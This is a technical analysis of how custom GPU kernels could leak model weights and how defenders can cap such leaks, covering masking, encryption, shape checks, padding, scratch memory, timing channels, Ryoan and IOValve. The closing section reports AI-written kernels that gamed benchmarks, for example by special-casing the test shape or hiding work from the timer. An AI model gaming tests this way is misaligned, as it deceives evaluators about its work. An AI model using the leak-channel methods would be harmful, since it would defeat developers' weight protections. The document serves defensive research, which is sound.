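A program that copies the last 5 bits of a 32-bit secret has 32 possible outputs, so it leaks log₂ 32 = 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown. A program with only one possible output leaks 0 bits and satisfies noninterference.

Smith measures uncertainty by the attacker's chance of guessing the whole secret in one try. He shows that the more common measure, Shannon entropy, can hide rare but complete leaks because it is an average. In his example, the secret is a random 64-bit number, and a program prints all of it if its last three bits are zero and otherwise prints 1. The program reveals one secret in eight completely, but by Shannon's measure it leaks only about 8.2 bits. A second program always prints the last 9 bits, which leaves the attacker one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the secret. By Shannon's measure the first program is safer, but by Smith's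 it leaks about 61 bits. A defender has reason to worry about a kernel that leaks little on most calls and heavily on a few. By either measure, though, the leak cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so counting outputs gives a safe upper limit.

For a multiplication kernel, the defender wants to count only what leaks beyond the product. Smith leaves such permitted flows to future work, but the formula adapts easily to a deterministic kernel. The defender fixes X and XW and counts the different outputs the kernel could still produce as W varies. For the kernels that return XW and 2XW, the count is one, so the extra leak is zero. If the kernel that alters the last digits can turn the same product into any of 1,024 versions, it leaks up to 10 extra bits per call.

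Leaks from repeated calls can add up at different rates. Smith compares two questions about a secret number: whether it equals a guess, and whether it is at least as large as the guess. Each has two possible answers, so it counts as one bit. Ten questions of the first kind can distinguish at most 11 cases, while ten of the second kind can distinguish 1,024. A defender who does not know how a hostile kernel chooses what to leak should assume the worst and multiply the limit per call by the number of calls. At 10 bits per call, a billion calls could leak up to 1.25 gigabytes, or about nine matrices the size of W.

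## Which kernels need readable weights, and whether encryption could avoid it

The argument's first premise is that some kernels must read W in a form a thief could use. But many kernels receive no weights, and cryptographers have found ways for a machine to multiply by a matrix it cannot read.

### Sorting kernels by their operands

A defender can tell which kernels receive weights by listing each kernel's operands, without analysing its code. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes seven operations in each layer of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, that multiply activations X by a weight matrix W to give Y = XW. The kernels for all seven therefore read weights. Three of the operations produce the queries, keys and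 values for attention, one processes the output of attention, and three belong to the feed-forward network, which handles each token separately.

Developers often store weights in fewer bits to save memory. Storing W in the running example at 4 bits per weight, with a 2-byte scaling factor for every 128 weights, shrinks it from 128 MiB to 33 MiB. The multiplication kernel reads the compressed numbers and scaling factors, expands them into approximate weights in fast on-chip memory, and multiplies X by those. Compression doesn't keep the weights secret, because the compressed numbers and their scaling factors are a working copy of W. It also helps an attacker, because the 64 MiB output is now almost twice the size of the compressed matrix.

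The quantization kernel produces the compressed weights by reading W and writing it in fewer bits, so its correct output is itself a usable copy. Under delimited release, the declared result would be the secret, and comparing the output with a reference implementation would only confirm that the copy is good. The defender therefore has to keep that output wherever the weights stay. The same applies to kernels that rearrange a weight matrix or split it between accelerators, and to the embedding lookup at the start of a model, which copies one row of learned numbers for each token in the prompt. Someone who ran the lookup on the whole vocabulary and read the output would have the complete table.

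Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights to reduce the model's error. If G is the gradient for Y (how the error responds to each number in Y), the backward pass for Y = XW needs two more multiplications:

gradient for X = G·Wᵀ, and gradient for W = Xᵀ·G.

Only the first of these reads W. An optimizer kernel then updates the weights. In the simplest method, it subtracts a small multiple of the gradient for W from W, so it reads the old weights and writes the new ones. The kernel that computes the gradient for W receives no weights, but its output still needs protection because, with the simplest method, the sum of those gradients over all of training gives the difference between the final weights and the initial ones.

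| Kernel | Weights it reads | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | W | Activations |
| Multiplication with compressed weights | Compressed W and scaling factors | Activations |
| Quantization | W | W in fewer bits |
| Embedding lookup | Embedding table | Rows of the table |
| Backward pass, gradient for X | W | Gradient for X |
| Backward pass, gradient for W | None | Gradient for W |
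| Optimizer | W | Updated W |
| Normalisation | Usually a short list of learned scales | Activations |
| Standard attention | None | Activations |
| Attention with fused projections | Projection matrices | Activations |
| Softmax, or a fixed activation function | None | Activations |

### Attention usually needs no weights

Some important kernels in a transformer, such as attention, don't need weights. Attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens. It compares a token's query with the other tokens' keys, turns the resulting scores into proportions with a function called softmax, and mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. The queries, keys and values are activations that other kernels have already computed by multiplying X by three weight matrices, in steps called projections. A standard attention kernel such as FlashAttention receives only these activations.

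Fan and colleagues built a system that encrypts the activations and leaves the weights readable. Each of the seven projections therefore multiplies encrypted activations by readable weights. The two multiplications inside attention use no weights, so they involve only encrypted numbers.

With per-buffer bounds checks, a defender could therefore let a researcher run a custom attention kernel without giving it any weight matrix. The kernel would still handle numbers computed from weights, such as the attention keys. Someone who had both X and those keys could solve for the matrix that connects them, just as with Y, but a standard attention kernel doesn't receive X.

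Some attention kernels do receive weights. A large fused kernel may compute the projections itself, in which case it needs their matrices. Other implementations absorb one projection matrix into another. If a query is xA and a key is cB, where A and B are weight matrices, then comparing them means computing

(xA)(cB)ᵀ = x(ABᵀ)cᵀ.

A developer can compute ABᵀ in advance and use it in place of A and B. If the attention kernel performs the multiplication by ABᵀ, it receives a matrix that is as useful to a thief as A and B would be for this step. A defender should therefore classify an attention kernel by the operands it receives rather than by its name.

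### How fusion brings weights into more kernels

Separate kernels pass results to each other through the accelerator's main memory, which is slow compared with its arithmetic. Suppose one kernel reads X and W and writes their product Y, and a second reads Y, applies an activation function to every number, and writes the result. Even if each kernel reads every number only once, the two move 384 MiB. A fused kernel applies the function before the numbers leave the chip and moves 256 MiB, a third less.

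The saving is much larger for compressed weights when a model generates text one token at a time. X is then a single row of 16 KiB, and almost all the traffic comes from W. A separate kernel to expand W would read 33 MiB and write 128 MiB, and the multiplication kernel would then read those 128 MiB back, for a total of 289 MiB. A fused kernel would read 33 MiB.

Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, measured the effect of fusion on a different kind of workload, computation on encrypted data. Fusion made the two smallest of their four benchmarks 2.6 and 3.3 times as fast, partly by reducing memory traffic and partly by avoiding the overhead of launching many very short kernels. They also point out that a heavily fused kernel suits only one application, so programmers have to repeat the work for each new one. This helps to explain why developers keep writing custom kernels. (Their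 own remedy is a compiler that fuses kernels automatically, which on one benchmark beat an expert's hand-fused kernels by 22%.)

Fusion makes the defender's job harder because it puts code that needs no weights into kernels that receive them. An activation function, for example, needs only Y, but a researcher who wants to try a new one at full speed may write it into a fused kernel, which needs W.

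### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In principle, a kernel could use it to multiply by W without having W in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025), a design guide for running models in trusted execution environments, rejected this option. It judged that the technique was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that inference (running a trained model) requires, so inference needs fully decrypted weights.

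Several research groups have since published encrypted versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They use the CKKS encryption scheme, which packs a list of numbers into one ciphertext and can add, multiply and rotate such lists. Programmers have to approximate everything else, including softmax, with these operations. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before it needs bootstrapping, a slow operation that makes further multiplications possible. The version by Jayashankar and colleagues needs 5,890 bootstraps to process one prompt.

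*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fastest of these systems. The table shows how long each system took to process a 128-token prompt.

| Reported by | Nvidia hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues, unencrypted | One H100 | 0.03 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | One H100 | 370 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Eight B200s | 43 s |
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366 s |
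| You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |

On one H100, encryption makes the model about 12,000 times slower in the oldest of these systems and about 3,000 times slower in the newest. Most of that improvement probably comes from improvements to the encrypted version of the model. When You and colleagues ran the same version as Jayashankar and colleagues on two to eight GPUs, their system was only 1.14 to 1.24 times as fast as Jayashankar and colleagues' system. These times cover only processing the prompt. Jayashankar and colleagues leave generating further tokens efficiently to future work.

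Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. If processing time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would take more than three hours on one H100 to process the same short prompt. Their 2025 judgement therefore still holds for frontier models.

Hiding weights would probably add even more overhead than these figures suggest, because all three systems hide the user's prompt and leave the weights readable. A developer could instead encrypt the weights and leave the prompt readable, but the first multiplication would produce encrypted activations, so later layers would have to multiply two encrypted numbers together. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) singles out this kind of multiplication as especially computationally demanding.

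Memory would also be a problem, because even the readable weights of Llama 3 8B take up 112 terabytes in the format CKKS needs, about 7,000 times their size in bfloat16. Jayashankar and colleagues reduced this to 982 gigabytes by exploiting regular patterns in the encoded numbers. Encrypted weights would look random, so they would have no such patterns to exploit.

Homomorphic encryption would not completely prevent the leak either. A hostile kernel could not read the encrypted W, but it could still compute with it and return an encrypted piece of W instead of the encrypted product. If a trusted program then decrypted the result and passed it on, the attacker would receive readable weights. Jayashankar and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption does not by itself guarantee a correct result, so the defender would still have to check the output.

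### Masking the weights

Masking is much cheaper. A trusted program adds a matrix of random numbers, R, to W and gives the kernel only the sum. Here it is simplest to put the weights on the left and let x be a single column of activations. The kernel computes (W + R)x, and the trusted program subtracts Rx:

(W + R)x − Rx = Wx.

For example, let W be the row (2, 3) and x a column of two ones, so that Wx = 5, and suppose we keep only the last digit of every sum. If R is (9, 4), then W + R is (1, 7) and the kernel returns 8. The trusted program computes Rx = 3 and subtracts it to get 5. The row (1, 7) gives the kernel no information about W, because for every possible W exactly one R produces (1, 7), and all values of R were equally likely.

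Masking even limits what a hostile kernel can do with its output. If the kernel returns some other number z, the trusted program obtains

z − Rx = Wx + [z − (W + R)x].

The part in brackets depends only on x and W + R, and W + R reveals nothing about W. The answer is wrong, but it contains no information about W beyond Wx. The same reasoning covers the kernel's running time. (The defender would still want to check the results, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.)

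Computing Rx takes as many multiplications as computing Wx, about 67 million for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. The trusted program would therefore save no work compared with computing Wx itself.

One way to reduce this overhead is to do the work in advance. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) does this to hide the inputs, not the weights. It runs a neural network inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor and delegates the multiplications to a faster, untrusted GPU. Before any user data arrives, the trusted program chooses a random column r and computes Wr. To process an input x, it sends x + r to the GPU, receives W(x + r) and subtracts Wr to get Wx. It can also test the GPU's answers with Freivalds' check, a quick randomised method. With both protections, the image-recognition networks tested ran 4 to 11 times as fast as they did entirely inside the trusted environment.

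The GPU in Slalom can read W, and Tramèr and Boneh state that they do not try to hide it. The trusted program can compute Wr early because it chooses r itself. This shortcut does not work for masked weights, because Rx depends on x, which is usually unknown until the prompt arrives.

A defender can't safely give R to another untrusted accelerator to compute Rx if the same attacker wrote the kernels on both machines. One kernel could return a piece of W + R and the other the matching piece of R, and the trusted program would then get a piece of W when it subtracted the two.

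### Masks with a hidden structure

The remaining option is to choose an R that makes Rx fast to compute. *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) proposes masks called trapdoored matrices. Such a matrix looks random to anyone without its key, but whoever holds the key can multiply by it quickly. A closely related construction in the paper produces random-looking columns by combining a smaller set of random columns and then adding random errors in a few places. The combinations make the multiplication fast, and the errors keep an attacker from detecting the pattern with ordinary algebra.

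The secrecy of these masks depends on the hardness of a problem called learning parity with noise, which cryptographers consider plausible but have not proved. Newer proposals depend on other assumptions. *Fast Bounded-Independence Functions and Their Duals* (2026) relies on the hardness of a variant of a related problem, and the security of the construction in *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) is still a conjecture.

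Masking already works on large models. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses structured masks to hide a user's input, and an appendix extends the method to hide a proprietary weight matrix. The paper compares its system with MOSAIC, which hides both the input and the model. MOSAIC ran Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with about 72 billion parameters, with three untrusted GPUs, and its trusted side spent 43 milliseconds on each generated token. MOSAIC adds noise to the outputs and does not check the untrusted GPUs' results, but hiding the weights this way still adds far less overhead than homomorphic encryption.

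Masking is much less useful for custom kernels, because it works only for linear operations such as matrix multiplication. If a kernel applied an activation function to (W + R)x, the trusted program could no longer remove the mask by subtraction. Every product therefore has to go back to the trusted program before the next nonlinear step, which rules out most of the fusion that makes custom kernels worth writing. The untrusted kernel can then do only plain multiplication, for which the defender usually already has a fast, trusted library kernel.

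Masks also undo the benefit of compression. Merbaum and colleagues convert weights to integers in a 31-bit range because rounding would make the subtraction inexact. At 4 bytes per number, W + R takes 256 MiB, nearly eight times the size of the compressed W.

In training, the weights change at every step. An optimizer kernel could in principle update masked weights, because subtracting the gradient step from W + R gives the new W plus the same R. But Maverick also precomputes products from the masked matrix, and it would have to recompute them after every update. Tramèr and Boneh leave private training as an open problem. Quantization is harder still because rounding is not linear, so a kernel that has only W + R cannot round W correctly.

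Some schemes that need less computation only disguise the weights, for example by shuffling or rescaling the rows and columns of W. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that disguising the weights and recovering the output must take much less computation than the multiplication itself, which makes strong protection difficult. Researchers have broken published schemes of this kind.

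### A matter of cost

As of late 2026, kernels that multiply by weights at full speed need readable weights in practice, in both inference and training. So do quantization, optimizer and embedding kernels. Standard attention, softmax and fixed activation functions don't need them unless they are fused with a multiplication by weights.

Plain multiplication during inference doesn't strictly require readable weights. A developer could mask them today by using extra accelerators and memory and making a round trip to the trusted side after each product. Homomorphic encryption could in principle also handle fused kernels, but at present it would make them thousands of times slower, which defeats the purpose of writing a faster kernel. The claim that kernels need readable weights is therefore strongest for the custom kernels that researchers have most reason to write.

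Even if encryption added little overhead, the defender would still have to trust some code, because some program has to hold W, the decryption key or the mask. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept this for trusted execution environments. They require the program inside to use the weights only as strictly needed for inference, and they rely on code audits to ensure this.

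## How much outputs, padding and timing can carry

The number of different results a kernel can produce limits how much it can leak in one call, even when it can read the weights. A defender can therefore cap a leak without knowing how the kernel's author would carry it out, most simply by fixing the size of the output. But a kernel can also leak through data it leaves in padding or temporary memory and through how long it takes to finish, so the defender has to limit these too.

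### What an output-shape check enforces

Before a kernel runs, the program that calls it declares what the output should look like. An output-shape check enforces the number of dimensions, their sizes, the number type and the length of the buffer in memory. In the running example, Y must be a 4,096 × 8,192 array of bfloat16 numbers, so its buffer is 64 MiB long.

The check limits the leak through Y to 64 MiB per call, the size of the buffer. The check accepts any numbers of the right type, whether they are the correct product, a copy of some weights or a product with altered last digits. W takes up 128 MiB, so two correctly shaped outputs can hold all of it. At 4 bits per weight, W shrinks to 32 MiB, or 33 MiB with its scaling factors, and fits in one output. A 1 TB model would fit in about 14,900 outputs.

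The cap depends heavily on the declaration:

| Declared output | Capacity per call | Calls needed to carry W |
|---|---|---|
| Y in a 4-byte number type | 128 MiB | 1 |
| Y in bfloat16 | 64 MiB | 2 |
| One row of Y in bfloat16 | 16 KiB | 8,192 |
| One 4-byte number | 32 bits | 33,554,432 |

A multiplication returns a single row when the model generates text one token at a time. Some kernels return even less, such as a single 4-byte number for the average size of the weights in W, which a developer might track during training. At 10,000 calls a second, that kernel would need 56 minutes to leak W and 289 days to leak a 1 TB model. The shape check is a serious obstacle here, and the defender can strengthen it by running the kernel less often. The check is a weak obstacle for a large multiplication, because the correct answer is already 64 MiB.

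The defender has to add up all the declared outputs. JAX's *Foreign function interface (FFI)*, a tutorial on calling external code from JAX, includes a normalisation function that returns the normalised array plus one extra number per row for the backward pass. For 4,096 rows, those extra numbers add 16 KiB. The defender must also fix each output's size in advance. If the kernel could return anywhere from 1 to 4,096 rows, the number of rows would carry 12 bits even if every row contained only zeros.

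### Who carries out the check

XLA, the compiler behind JAX, already prevents a kernel from requesting a larger output. According to OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls*, the runtime allocates the result buffers and the custom code writes into them.

XLA's checks of number types and dimensions are meant to catch callers who pass the wrong buffers. They are less useful against a hostile author because they run in a handler, which is code supplied with the custom kernel, and the author could leave them out. In JAX, the declared shape is only "expected to match" the kernel's output. The defender therefore needs a per-buffer bounds check, such as GPUShield's, to stop a kernel from writing past the end of Y.

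The handler that launches a GPU kernel creates a further problem because it runs on the host's CPU, and OpenXLA notes that it could do something else instead of launching the kernel. Unless the defender confines it separately, the handler may be able to use the files and network connections of the program that called it, so weights could leak despite a limit on Y. The handler also reports whether the call succeeded, and an error can include a text message. If that message ends up in a log, it is another output, with no declared size. The defender should write the launching code, accept only the kernel from the researcher, and replace all error messages with a single fixed one.

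### Padding

Real data often doesn't fill the last of a kernel's fixed-size tiles. For example, if X contains 4,000 tokens and each tile has 128 rows, the kernel needs 32 tiles, and the last one holds only 32 tokens. If the output buffer has room for complete tiles, it holds 4,096 rows, and the last 96 belong to no token. At 16 KiB per row, this padding amounts to 1.5 MiB.

Padding is only 2% of the buffer, so it adds little for a kernel that can write anything to Y. It becomes important once the defender checks the values in Y, because a comparison with the correct product covers the 4,000 rows that belong to tokens and may ignore the rest. The padding of 86 calls can hold all of W.

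Padding can take up a much larger share of a small tensor. The most common tile on TPUs is 8 by 128, according to OpenXLA's *Tiled layout*. With that tile, a result with 9 rows and 130 columns occupies 16 rows and 256 columns, so 71% of its memory is padding. OpenXLA's *Shapes and layout* describes another kind of padding, which XLA adds at the end of an array to bring its length up to a required multiple.

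Memory isolation can itself add padding. The bounds-checking design Let-Me-In makes every buffer's size a power of two, so a Y with 4,097 rows would need a 128 MiB buffer. Almost half of that buffer would be empty but still within the bounds the hardware enforces.

Checking only the dimensions misses the padding. The declared shape of 4,000 by 8,192 takes up 62.5 MiB, but the buffer is 64 MiB, so the defender has to compare the two sizes and account for the extra 1.5 MiB.

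One remedy is to choose dimensions that fill the tiles. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU performance guide* advises this for efficiency, since padding wastes memory and leaves part of the processor idle, and it mentions a tool that shows how much padding the compiler has added. But the number of tokens varies between requests, so a developer can't always choose it. Trusted code could instead fill the spare rows of X with zeros. The correct product for those rows is then also zero, so the defender can check them like any other rows.

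Pallas, the kernel language in JAX, instead discards whatever a kernel writes past the edge of an array, according to JAX's *Grids and BlockSpecs*. If an array has 90 columns and the blocks are 20 columns wide, the fifth block extends ten columns past the edge, and the values in those columns are left out of the result. This is what a defender wants, provided that trusted code does the discarding and no copy stays in memory. Input padding is less reassuring, because JAX leaves its values unspecified and tells programmers to assume that they are "garbage". That description doesn't rule out data left over from an earlier computation.

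### Scratch space and leftover data

Many kernels need scratch space, which is temporary memory for intermediate results. A programmer can provide it by declaring an extra output that no later step reads. In an OpenXLA example, a custom call has one output of 512 numbers and another of 1,024, and the larger one is used only as scratch space.

Scratch space has a declared shape, so it can pass a shape check. A checker can hardly compare its final contents with a correct result, because they depend on how the kernel's author organised the computation. Scratch space can also be large. A multiplication kernel that splits its long sums into four parts might store four partial versions of Y. At 2 bytes per number, these together take up 256 MiB, twice the size of W.

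Data left in scratch space leaks only if a later kernel reads it, which can happen because programs reuse memory. XLA assigns buffers according to how long the program needs each tensor, so one region may hold several tensors in succession. A kernel that reads its buffer before writing to it may read data an earlier kernel left there.

Even a kernel with no malicious code can leak weights this way. The multiplication kernel copies pieces of W into fast on-chip memory and may leave them there when it finishes. The next kernel might take only activations as operands, but it could still read some of those weights if nothing clears the memory first. A defender who sorts kernels by their operands therefore relies on that memory being cleared between kernels.

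Trusted code can prevent leaks through padding and leftover data by allocating every buffer, clearing it before and after the kernel runs, and passing on only the 4,000 valid rows of the result. The first clearing stops the kernel from reading data that others left in memory, and the second stops others from reading what the kernel left.

These precautions add memory traffic. With 4,000 tokens, the multiplication has to move at least 253 MiB (62.5 MiB for X, 128 MiB for W and 62.5 MiB for Y). Overwriting the 96 spare rows with zeros adds 1.5 MiB, or 0.6%. Clearing the whole output buffer in advance adds 64 MiB, or 25%. Copying the valid rows to a new buffer adds 125 MiB, or 49%, because the trusted code has to read and write each row. The running time would probably increase by a smaller percentage, since arithmetic usually takes longer than memory traffic in a multiplication of this size.

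The defender can therefore overwrite padding in place with very little work. Scratch space takes more work, because clearing 256 MiB takes about as much memory traffic as the multiplication itself. The defender can reduce this work by reserving a region for kernels that already have access to the same weights, and clearing it only before a program with fewer permissions receives it.

### Running time as a channel

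A kernel can also leak information by varying how long it takes. The reader only needs to notice when the kernel finishes and doesn't need access to Y. If the reader can tell 16 durations apart, each call carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Doubling the number of durations adds only one bit.

Suppose that the kernel runs 10,000 times a second. This figure and the 16 durations are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The rate is then

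4 bits × 10,000 calls per second = 40,000 bits per second.

W contains 2³⁰ bits, so leaking it would take about 7.5 hours. A 1 TB model would take more than six years, or about a year and seven months if the attacker leaked only 4 bits per weight.

Assuming 16 distinguishable durations favors the attacker, because at 10,000 calls a second each call has only 100 microseconds, and ordinary variation in running time would make the durations hard to tell apart. But large models run on many accelerators, and an attacker who could time 100 of them separately would need only 23 days to leak 1 TB. The channel is slow compared with Y, but a defender can't dismiss it for that reason alone.

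At this rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 64 calls, or 6.4 milliseconds. Even at one bit per second, it would leak in a little over four minutes. Slowing a channel down therefore gives a key almost no protection, though it does protect weights because they are so large. An attacker who has already copied an encrypted file of weights needs only the key to get the model. A multiplication kernel doesn't need the key, so memory isolation can keep the key away from it.

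### Closing the timing channel

The defender can make time harder to measure by removing precise clocks from programs inside the protected area that don't need them. This is only a partial defence, because a program can estimate time by counting its own steps, and someone measuring from outside the protected area has their own clock.

Fixed release times work better. Trusted code holds each result until a time set in advance, so the reader always observes the same duration, which carries 0 bits. Every call takes as long as the slowest one allowed, but this adds little delay for a plain matrix multiplication, whose workload depends on the shapes of X and W and hardly at all on their values. If a kernel misses its deadline, the trusted code has to stop it and report a failure. Each call's success or failure can carry one bit, but a hostile kernel couldn't use that bit often if the defender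 investigated every failure.

If the reader is outside the protected area, the defender needs to control only the results that leave it, so delaying every kernel would be wasteful. Suppose one result leaves each second, at one of 16 possible moments. The timing then carries 4 bits a second, however many kernels ran. Leaking W would take eight and a half years, but leaking a key would take only 64 seconds.

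Controlling when outputs are released does not stop a leak to a reader whose program shares hardware with the kernel. The kernel can change how busy the shared memory or caches are many times during one call, and the reader's program can measure those changes, so the number of calls no longer limits the leak. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) report in *IOValve* that researchers have recently found many high-bandwidth covert channels in shared processor hardware, and programs that share a GPU face the same kind of risk. The remedy is to run untrusted kernels on hardware that no potential reader's program shares.

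### Ryoan: fixed output sizes

Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) built Ryoan, a sandbox that fixes output sizes and clears memory between requests. They designed it for people who send secret data, such as tax documents or genetic records, to online services they don't trust. The service's code runs as a module inside the sandbox, which runs in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor.

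In Ryoan, a module that has received secret data can no longer call the operating system, and the size of its output must be a fixed function of the size of its input. A spam filter, for example, returns the message plus a constant number of bytes for its verdict. Ryoan pads outputs that are too short and cuts off those that are too long. If the output goes to another module, that module's sandbox removes the padding first, so padding can't carry information between modules.

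Ryoan also resets the module's memory after each request. Restarting the module every time would take too long. In one test, a virus scanner needed 24 seconds to load its database and about 0.12 seconds to scan an email. Ryoan instead saves a copy of the memory before any secret arrives, and later restores only the parts that changed.

The tests ran four services on a laptop, with some processor features emulated. Compared with ordinary Linux, image recognition took 27% longer and a service that predicted diseases took 419% longer. The disease service did very little computation on each of its 20,000 short requests, so the fixed overhead dominated. Restoring memory alone added 55%. These figures do not reliably predict the overhead on modern accelerators, but they suggest that a defender should clear memory after large pieces of work rather than small ones.

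Ryoan doesn't close the timing channel. Hunt and colleagues describe fixed processing times, which would close it, but leave them to future work. They also suggest rounding each duration up to one of a few preset values. With eight values, a module could leak three bits per request. Ryoan's guarantee excludes leaks through execution time, caches, page faults and other hardware effects. It also excludes denial of service, since a module can always refuse to work.

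The design restricts a module to one use of the timing channel per request, because the module processes each input only once. This helps when each request contains a different secret. But W is the same in every call, so a kernel could leak a different part each time until the attacker had all of it. Hunt and colleagues warn of a similar danger if a user submits the same data repeatedly and the module has access to random numbers.

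Ryoan also differs in returning the result to the user whose secret it is protecting, so it doesn't need to keep that secret out of the result. A developer could adopt Ryoan's fixed sizes and clean memory for kernels, but would still have to stop the values in Y from leaking the weights.

### IOValve: regular traffic from a separate device

IOValve draws its boundary around whole machines, which avoids many of the hardware effects that Ryoan excludes. The untrusted software runs alone on a machine whose only connection to the outside is a network cable. A data processing unit sits at the machine's end of the cable. This network device is effectively a separate computer, with its own processor and memory. The owner of the secret data chooses the device's software and can use attestation to confirm that it is running.

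The device fetches outgoing data from the machine, encrypts it and sends packets of equal size at fixed intervals. If the machine has nothing to send, the device sends dummy data, which looks the same once encrypted. In principle, the pattern of network traffic is the same whatever the kernels are doing, so it carries 0 bits.

The device needs its own memory for this. If the network hardware used the machine's memory, untrusted code could delay packets by keeping that memory busy. Lee and colleagues tested this by putting the memory under full load and timing small network writes. The average time rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds with the machine's memory, but only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds with the device's.

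They also compared the full range of times with and without load, using a statistic that is 0 if the two sets of times have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The statistic was 1 for the machine's memory and 0.069 for the device's. In a second test, which put load on the connection between machine and device, the values were 0.997 and 0.09. With 1,000 measurements in each set, chance alone would push the statistic above about 0.06 only one time in twenty, so 0.069 and 0.09 may reflect a small remaining effect of the load. The tests did not use IOValve's fixed sending intervals, which should hide most of that effect.

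Regular traffic slowed the network down considerably but hardly affected the applications:

| Test | Effect of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Basic network throughput | 16.8–39.1% lower |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and 70B | 2.1–4.1% longer |
| Batch inference with Llama 3 8B | 1.4% lower throughput at the most efficient batch size |
| Training a molecular simulation model | 3.4% longer |
| Fine-tuning a molecular simulation model | 5.1% longer |

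The applications spent most of their time computing, so they could tolerate a slower network. The tests used only two machines, each with one older GPU. Faster GPUs would spend a larger share of their time waiting for data, so the overhead on a frontier developer's cluster could be higher.

IOValve is less suitable for chatbots because the lengths of prompts and replies are hard to predict, and hiding them would require larger packets, much of which would often be empty. IOValve also assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware, for example by plugging in a second network device.

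Like Ryoan, it delivers results only to the owner of the secret. It could prevent a hostile kernel from signalling to someone who monitors a developer's network, with modest overhead for training and large batches of inference. It would not prevent the kernel from leaking weights to a researcher who has permission to read Y, because the device would encrypt whatever the kernel wrote to Y and deliver it intact.

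### Capacities in the running example

Unless a row states otherwise, Y has its full 4,096 rows.

| Effect | Capacity per call | Check that limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in Y | 64 MiB | Output-shape check | All 64 MiB, unless trusted code also checks the values |
| A single 4-byte result | 32 bits | Output-shape check | 32 bits, which add up over many calls |
| Number of rows, if the kernel can choose it | 12 bits | Output size fixed in advance | Nothing |
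| Padding, with 4,000 valid rows | 1.5 MiB | Trusted code that clears or trims the buffer | Nothing, if it covers every copy |
| Scratch space for four partial results | 256 MiB | Trusted code that clears the memory before anyone else can read it | Nothing, if it also covers on-chip memory |
| Error message | Length of the message | One fixed message for all errors | 1 bit, for success or failure |
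| Running time, with 16 distinguishable durations | 4 bits | Fixed release time | At most 1 bit, for a missed deadline |
| Load on shared hardware | No fixed limit | Separate hardware for untrusted kernels | Effects on network traffic |
| Size and timing of network packets | Depends on the traffic | Equal packets at fixed intervals from a separate device | The contents, for anyone who may decrypt them |

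## Comparing a kernel with a reference implementation

A kernel that passes an output-shape check can still write weight data anywhere in the 64 MiB of Y. To restrict it further, the defender needs to know the correct values, which a reference implementation can compute. The defender can run the kernel on test inputs before deployment and approve it if its results match the reference, but this covers only the inputs tested. The defender can instead check the live results, which the kernel computes from the real X and W, before anyone else reads them. This check covers the same numbers that an attacker would receive.

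### Testing before deployment

Developers usually test a kernel by compiling it, running it on prepared inputs and comparing its output with that of the reference implementation. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error this test can miss. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written a kernel for the sigmoid function, which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Each thread handled four numbers at a time. If the length of the input was not a multiple of four, threads from different groups tried to write the leftover results to the same place. The kernel passed repeated tests, and Nvidia's tool for finding such conflicts also missed the error.

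That was an accident, but a hostile author would pick a condition that testers are unlikely to hit. Trying more inputs would hardly help, because X alone can take 2^536,870,912 different values.

### Kernels that pass tests without doing the work

Benchmarks for AI-written kernels show how easily a kernel can pass a test that it should fail. KernelBench, the best known, has 250 problems. In each, a language model receives a PyTorch program and must write a faster kernel that gives the same results. The scoring rewards shortcuts because it depends only on passing the test and on speed.

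*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's standard test inputs are all between 0 and 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The kernel checked whether its input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned the input unchanged. It passed with a reported 374x speedup. For any other shape it computed ReLU correctly, so a tester who varied only the shapes would have found nothing wrong.

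Sometimes an incorrect kernel passes because the test program is flawed. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write CUDA kernels, reports that KernelBench ran the reference first and then let the tested kernel reuse the memory that held the reference's answer. A kernel could compute part of the output, leave the reference's answer in the rest, and pass.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating, including calling the ready-made operation and then copying its result through a custom kernel that does nothing useful. Such a kernel outputs the correct numbers, so it leaks nothing through them, but passing the test does not show that the submitted kernel did the computation.

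*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a kernel that moves its work to a separate queue on the GPU. The timer then measures little more than the launch, and the correctness check still passes because the work has finished by the time the check runs. In a live check, a kernel that can keep running after the program treats it as finished might also change Y after the check. Trusted code should therefore wait until all of the kernel's work has ended, and then remove the kernel's permission to write.

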